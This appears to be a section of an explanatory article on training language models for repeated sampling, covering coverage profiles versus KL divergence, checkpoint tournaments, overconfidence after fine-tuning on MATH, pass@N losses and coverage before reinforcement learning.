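A sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no 1s. The model then gives 1s zero probability, so its KL divergence is infinite. Since this can happen with a sample of any size, the expected KL divergence is always infinite. But when the sample has no 1s, the profile is only 1% at every N, because the model is nearly right about the other 99% of outcomes. Once the sample is large enough for 1s to appear at more than half their true rate, the profile is zero for every N of 2 or more. A rare outcome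 therefore has little effect on the profile, either because it is too rare to matter much or because it is common enough for the model to learn.

Their main theorem extends this to general classes of models, assuming the class contains the data distribution. With high probability, the model in the class that assigns the highest likelihood to a sample of n responses has a profile no larger than a constant times the sum of two terms. The first is the complexity of the class divided by both n and ln N, and the second is a much coarser measure of complexity divided by n alone, plus a small allowance for an unrepresentative sample. Complexity is the logarithm of the number of models needed to approximate every model in the class, and the coarser measure treats two models as the same unless they differ by a large factor that grows with N. Unlike a comparable guarantee for KL divergence, neither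 term depends explicitly on the length of the responses, though some classes still grow more complex as responses get longer.

The reason lies in the logarithm. Suppose that a model makes 2% of the data at least 100 times too rare. In a sample of 10,000 responses, about 200 are of this kind, and each costs the model at least ln 100 = 4.6 nats compared with the true distribution, or 921 nats altogether. By moving the probability it saved to the other responses, the model can typically regain about 200 nats. The true distribution therefore fits the sample much better, and since it belongs to the class, the neglectful model can't be the one with the highest likelihood. (The complexity terms are there because in a large class some models fit the sample well by luck.)

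Likelihood is a better training loss for a model that will be sampled many times than one would guess from the weak KL inequality. If the model makes a response N times too rare, its loss on that response is ln N higher. This holds for every N, so nobody has to decide in advance how many draws users will make.

The argument applies to the exact maximum of the likelihood, which real training doesn't reach. For a simplified language model, whose next-token scores are weighted sums of fixed features, Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that one pass of ordinary gradient descent can leave a profile that grows with the length of the responses. Some prompts produce gradients so large that training needs small steps, which make the model learn too slowly from other prompts. Rescaling each step by the size of its gradient removes the dependence on length. They suspect that Adam, a widely used training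 algorithm, has a similar effect, but they haven't proved it.

### Losing coverage while the loss improves

The theorem's main assumption fails if the model can't represent its data, and another of the researchers' experiments shows what can happen then. Each graph had four valid paths. The source chose one path by a rule about odd and even numbers for 90% of the graphs, and by the opposite rule for the other 10%. A property of the graph that was too hard for the model to work out determined which rule applied. The researchers first trained the model on an equal mixture of the two rules, then fine-tuned it on the 90/10 mixture for 50,000 steps.

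During fine-tuning, the KL divergence kept falling, but the coverage profile improved at first and then got worse, as the model gave up the rarer rule to fit the common one better. The checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with the lowest KL divergence was therefore not the best one for repeated sampling. Training had overshot the point of best coverage, and memorisation can't explain this, because the model saw fresh graphs at every step. In the paper's 2026 version, KL divergence and coverage predict success about equally well for small N, but coverage predicts it better for larger N.

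The conflict is easy to calculate in an idealised case where the model can't tell the two kinds of graph apart, so it has to give the same probabilities for both.

| Checkpoint | Common rule's path | Rare rule's path | Average NLL | Pass@8 | Worst share against a rival (N = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 25% | 25% | 1.39 | 90.0% | 90% |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 99.6% | 0% |
| Late | 90% | 10% | 0.33 | 95.7% | 10% |

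The late checkpoint has the lowest loss such a model can reach, but the middle one does better with eight draws. The late checkpoint's disadvantage nearly disappears with 50 draws, when it also succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. The disadvantage would be greater if training pushed the rare path's probability well below 10%.

One can't directly choose the checkpoint with the best coverage profile, because nobody knows the true probabilities p(x). Chen, Huang and colleagues suggest a tournament instead. For each pair of checkpoints, one counts the share of held-out responses to which the second gives at least N times the probability that the first does. A checkpoint's score is its largest share against any rival, and the lowest score wins. The last column of the table shows the result. The late checkpoint gives the common path 3.6 times the early one's probability, so the early one loses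 on 90% of the responses. The middle checkpoint gives the rare path five times the late one's probability, so the late one loses on 10%. The middle checkpoint wins because no rival gives either path 3 times its probability. In the real experiment, too, the tournament picked a better checkpoint for repeated sampling than selecting by lowest KL divergence did.

The tournament doesn't require any candidate to match the data, but its guarantee is loose. For N = 10,000, one version guarantees roughly that the winner's profile at a million is as good as the best candidate's profile at 100, plus one percentage point, up to a constant factor and an allowance for sampling error. The tournament also can't detect responses that every candidate neglects, because no rival gives them a higher probability.

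### Overconfidence after fine-tuning

Slightly earlier, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) studied real mathematics problems in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*. They fine-tuned the language model Llama-3-8B with cross-entropy on 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, then tested it on 500 others. The model had to answer without showing any reasoning.

| Passes through the data | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4,000 (approx.) |
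|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

The last model is the best choice for drawing one answer, but the first is best for drawing 256. This couldn't happen on a single problem, where the chance that at least one of N answers is right (pass@N) is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which always rises with p, the chance that one answer is right. It can happen over many problems because a model can improve on some and get worse on others.

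Chen, Raventós and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence. As training went on, the model gave more and more probability to its most likely answer, which was usually wrong, so repeated samples kept producing it. Easy problems contributed to this, and near the end of the first pass, further training on the easiest ones already made pass@256 worse.

Their results are weaker evidence against low loss than the graph experiment, because the model saw the same problems up to four times and some of the decline may be ordinary overfitting. After the fourth pass, it failed to solve 37% of the test problems in about 4,000 draws each, compared with 17.5% after the first. A correct answer that rare typically has a loss of more than 8 nats, so the loss on new problems may well have risen too.

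A small calculation suggests that when a model is sampled many times, overconfidence does more harm than minimising cross-entropy. Suppose that a group of questions all look the same to a model, and that answer 1 is right for 60% of them and answer 2 for the rest. To maximise the chance of at least one correct draw, the model should give answer 1 a probability of 100% with one draw, 60% with two and 50.7% with 16. Cross-entropy is lowest at 60%. Chen, Raventós and colleagues treat minimising cross-entropy as equivalent to maximising pass@1 on the training set, which is true only if the model can learn every answer. With 16 draws, a model at 60% has no correct draw on only about one question in 9,000, while a model that gives answer 1 a probability of 99% has none on 34% of questions.

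Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, support this reading. Some of the models they studied produced less varied text than the people they were meant to imitate, and others produced more varied text. In every experiment, more fine-tuning data brought the variety closer to the human level. They also prove that the error in a model's variety is bounded if its cross-entropy on the whole population is close enough to the lowest possible.

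### Training for many draws

If one knows how many draws users will make, one can train for that number. Chen, Raventós and colleagues replace −ln p, where p is the model's probability for the right answer, with

−ln [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]

This is the NLL of finding the right answer at least once in N draws. Its gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by

F = N p (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹ / [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]

When N = 1, F is 1, so training is unchanged. When N = 256, F is 0.88 if p is 0.1%, 0.21 if p is 1%, and about 0.00003 if p is 5%. Training therefore almost stops on an answer that 256 draws would find anyway, and concentrates on less likely answers.

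Each version of this loss did best when the N in training was close to the N in testing, so no single version was best for every number of draws. The gains were smaller when the model wrote out its reasoning first. In that setting, after five passes, a version with N = 64 raised pass@64 from ordinary training's 60.9% to 64.3% but lowered pass@1 from 9.9% to 7.8%. Ordinary training also did less harm in that setting, lowering pass@64 only from 61.7% after three passes to 60.9% after five.

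In automated theorem proving, they applied the loss to each step of a proof. On one benchmark, with about 4,000 attempts per theorem, the model trained with the best setting proved 39.5% of the theorems, compared with 37.4% for the ordinary model. Five models trained with different settings together proved 43.6%, compared with 39.5% for the ordinary model with the same total number of attempts.

*Compute Aligned Training* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff for the language model Mistral-7B on MATH. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, a loss designed for 64 draws raised pass@64 by 7.8 points and lowered pass@1 by 2.3 points. A version designed for 16 draws did better than the others over most of the range, so it isn't always best to design the loss for the same number of draws used in testing.

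All these gains depend on recognising a right answer. A proof checker can do that for a theorem, but any judge of a letter or an essay is fallible. Drawing more samples can then lead to overshoot, as it did with the learned reward models.

### Coverage before reinforcement learning

Even users who draw only one answer may benefit from coverage if developers train the model further by reinforcement learning. When every sampled answer to a question fails, the model learns nothing directly from that question. Four draws include at least one right answer 4% of the time if each draw has a 1% chance of being right, and 34% of the time if each has a 10% chance.

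*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the coverage theorem, tests whether fine-tuning for coverage improves results at this stage. At each step, the method skips the training responses whose loss has fallen most since fine-tuning began and trains on the rest. The experiments used OLMo-3 7B, four sets of training data, and several mathematics and programming tests. Compared with standard fine-tuning, pass@16 rose in 15 of 18 combinations, by up to 17 points, and fell in three, by up to 2.7 points. Pass@1 rose in some cases and fell in others.

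They then gave both kinds of model the same reinforcement learning. On a set of Python programming problems, the order reversed for all three sets of training data:

| Fine-tuning data | Pass@1 before, standard | Pass@1 before, TailSFT | Pass@1 after, standard | Pass@1 after, TailSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode | 53.0% | 51.4% | 69.6% | 73.5% |
| Magicoder | 55.4% | 54.6% | 70.5% | 73.2% |
| OpenCodeInstruct | 58.3% | 55.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |

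In two comparisons on mathematics, TailSFT also led after reinforcement learning, by 1.2 and 2.6 points. In every programming comparison, the model with the higher pass@1 before reinforcement learning was the worse starting point.

These results fit the coverage account, but pass@16 is only a proxy for the profile, which counts whole responses, including their exact wording. Suppose the data contain 1,000 equally common derivations of the same answer, and a model always uses one of them. The model gives zero probability to 99.9% of the responses in the data, so its profile is about as bad as it can be, yet it gets the answer right on the first draw. Chen, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of final answers is a weaker requirement and is enough when only the answer counts. They do not settle how much coverage reinforcement learning needs.
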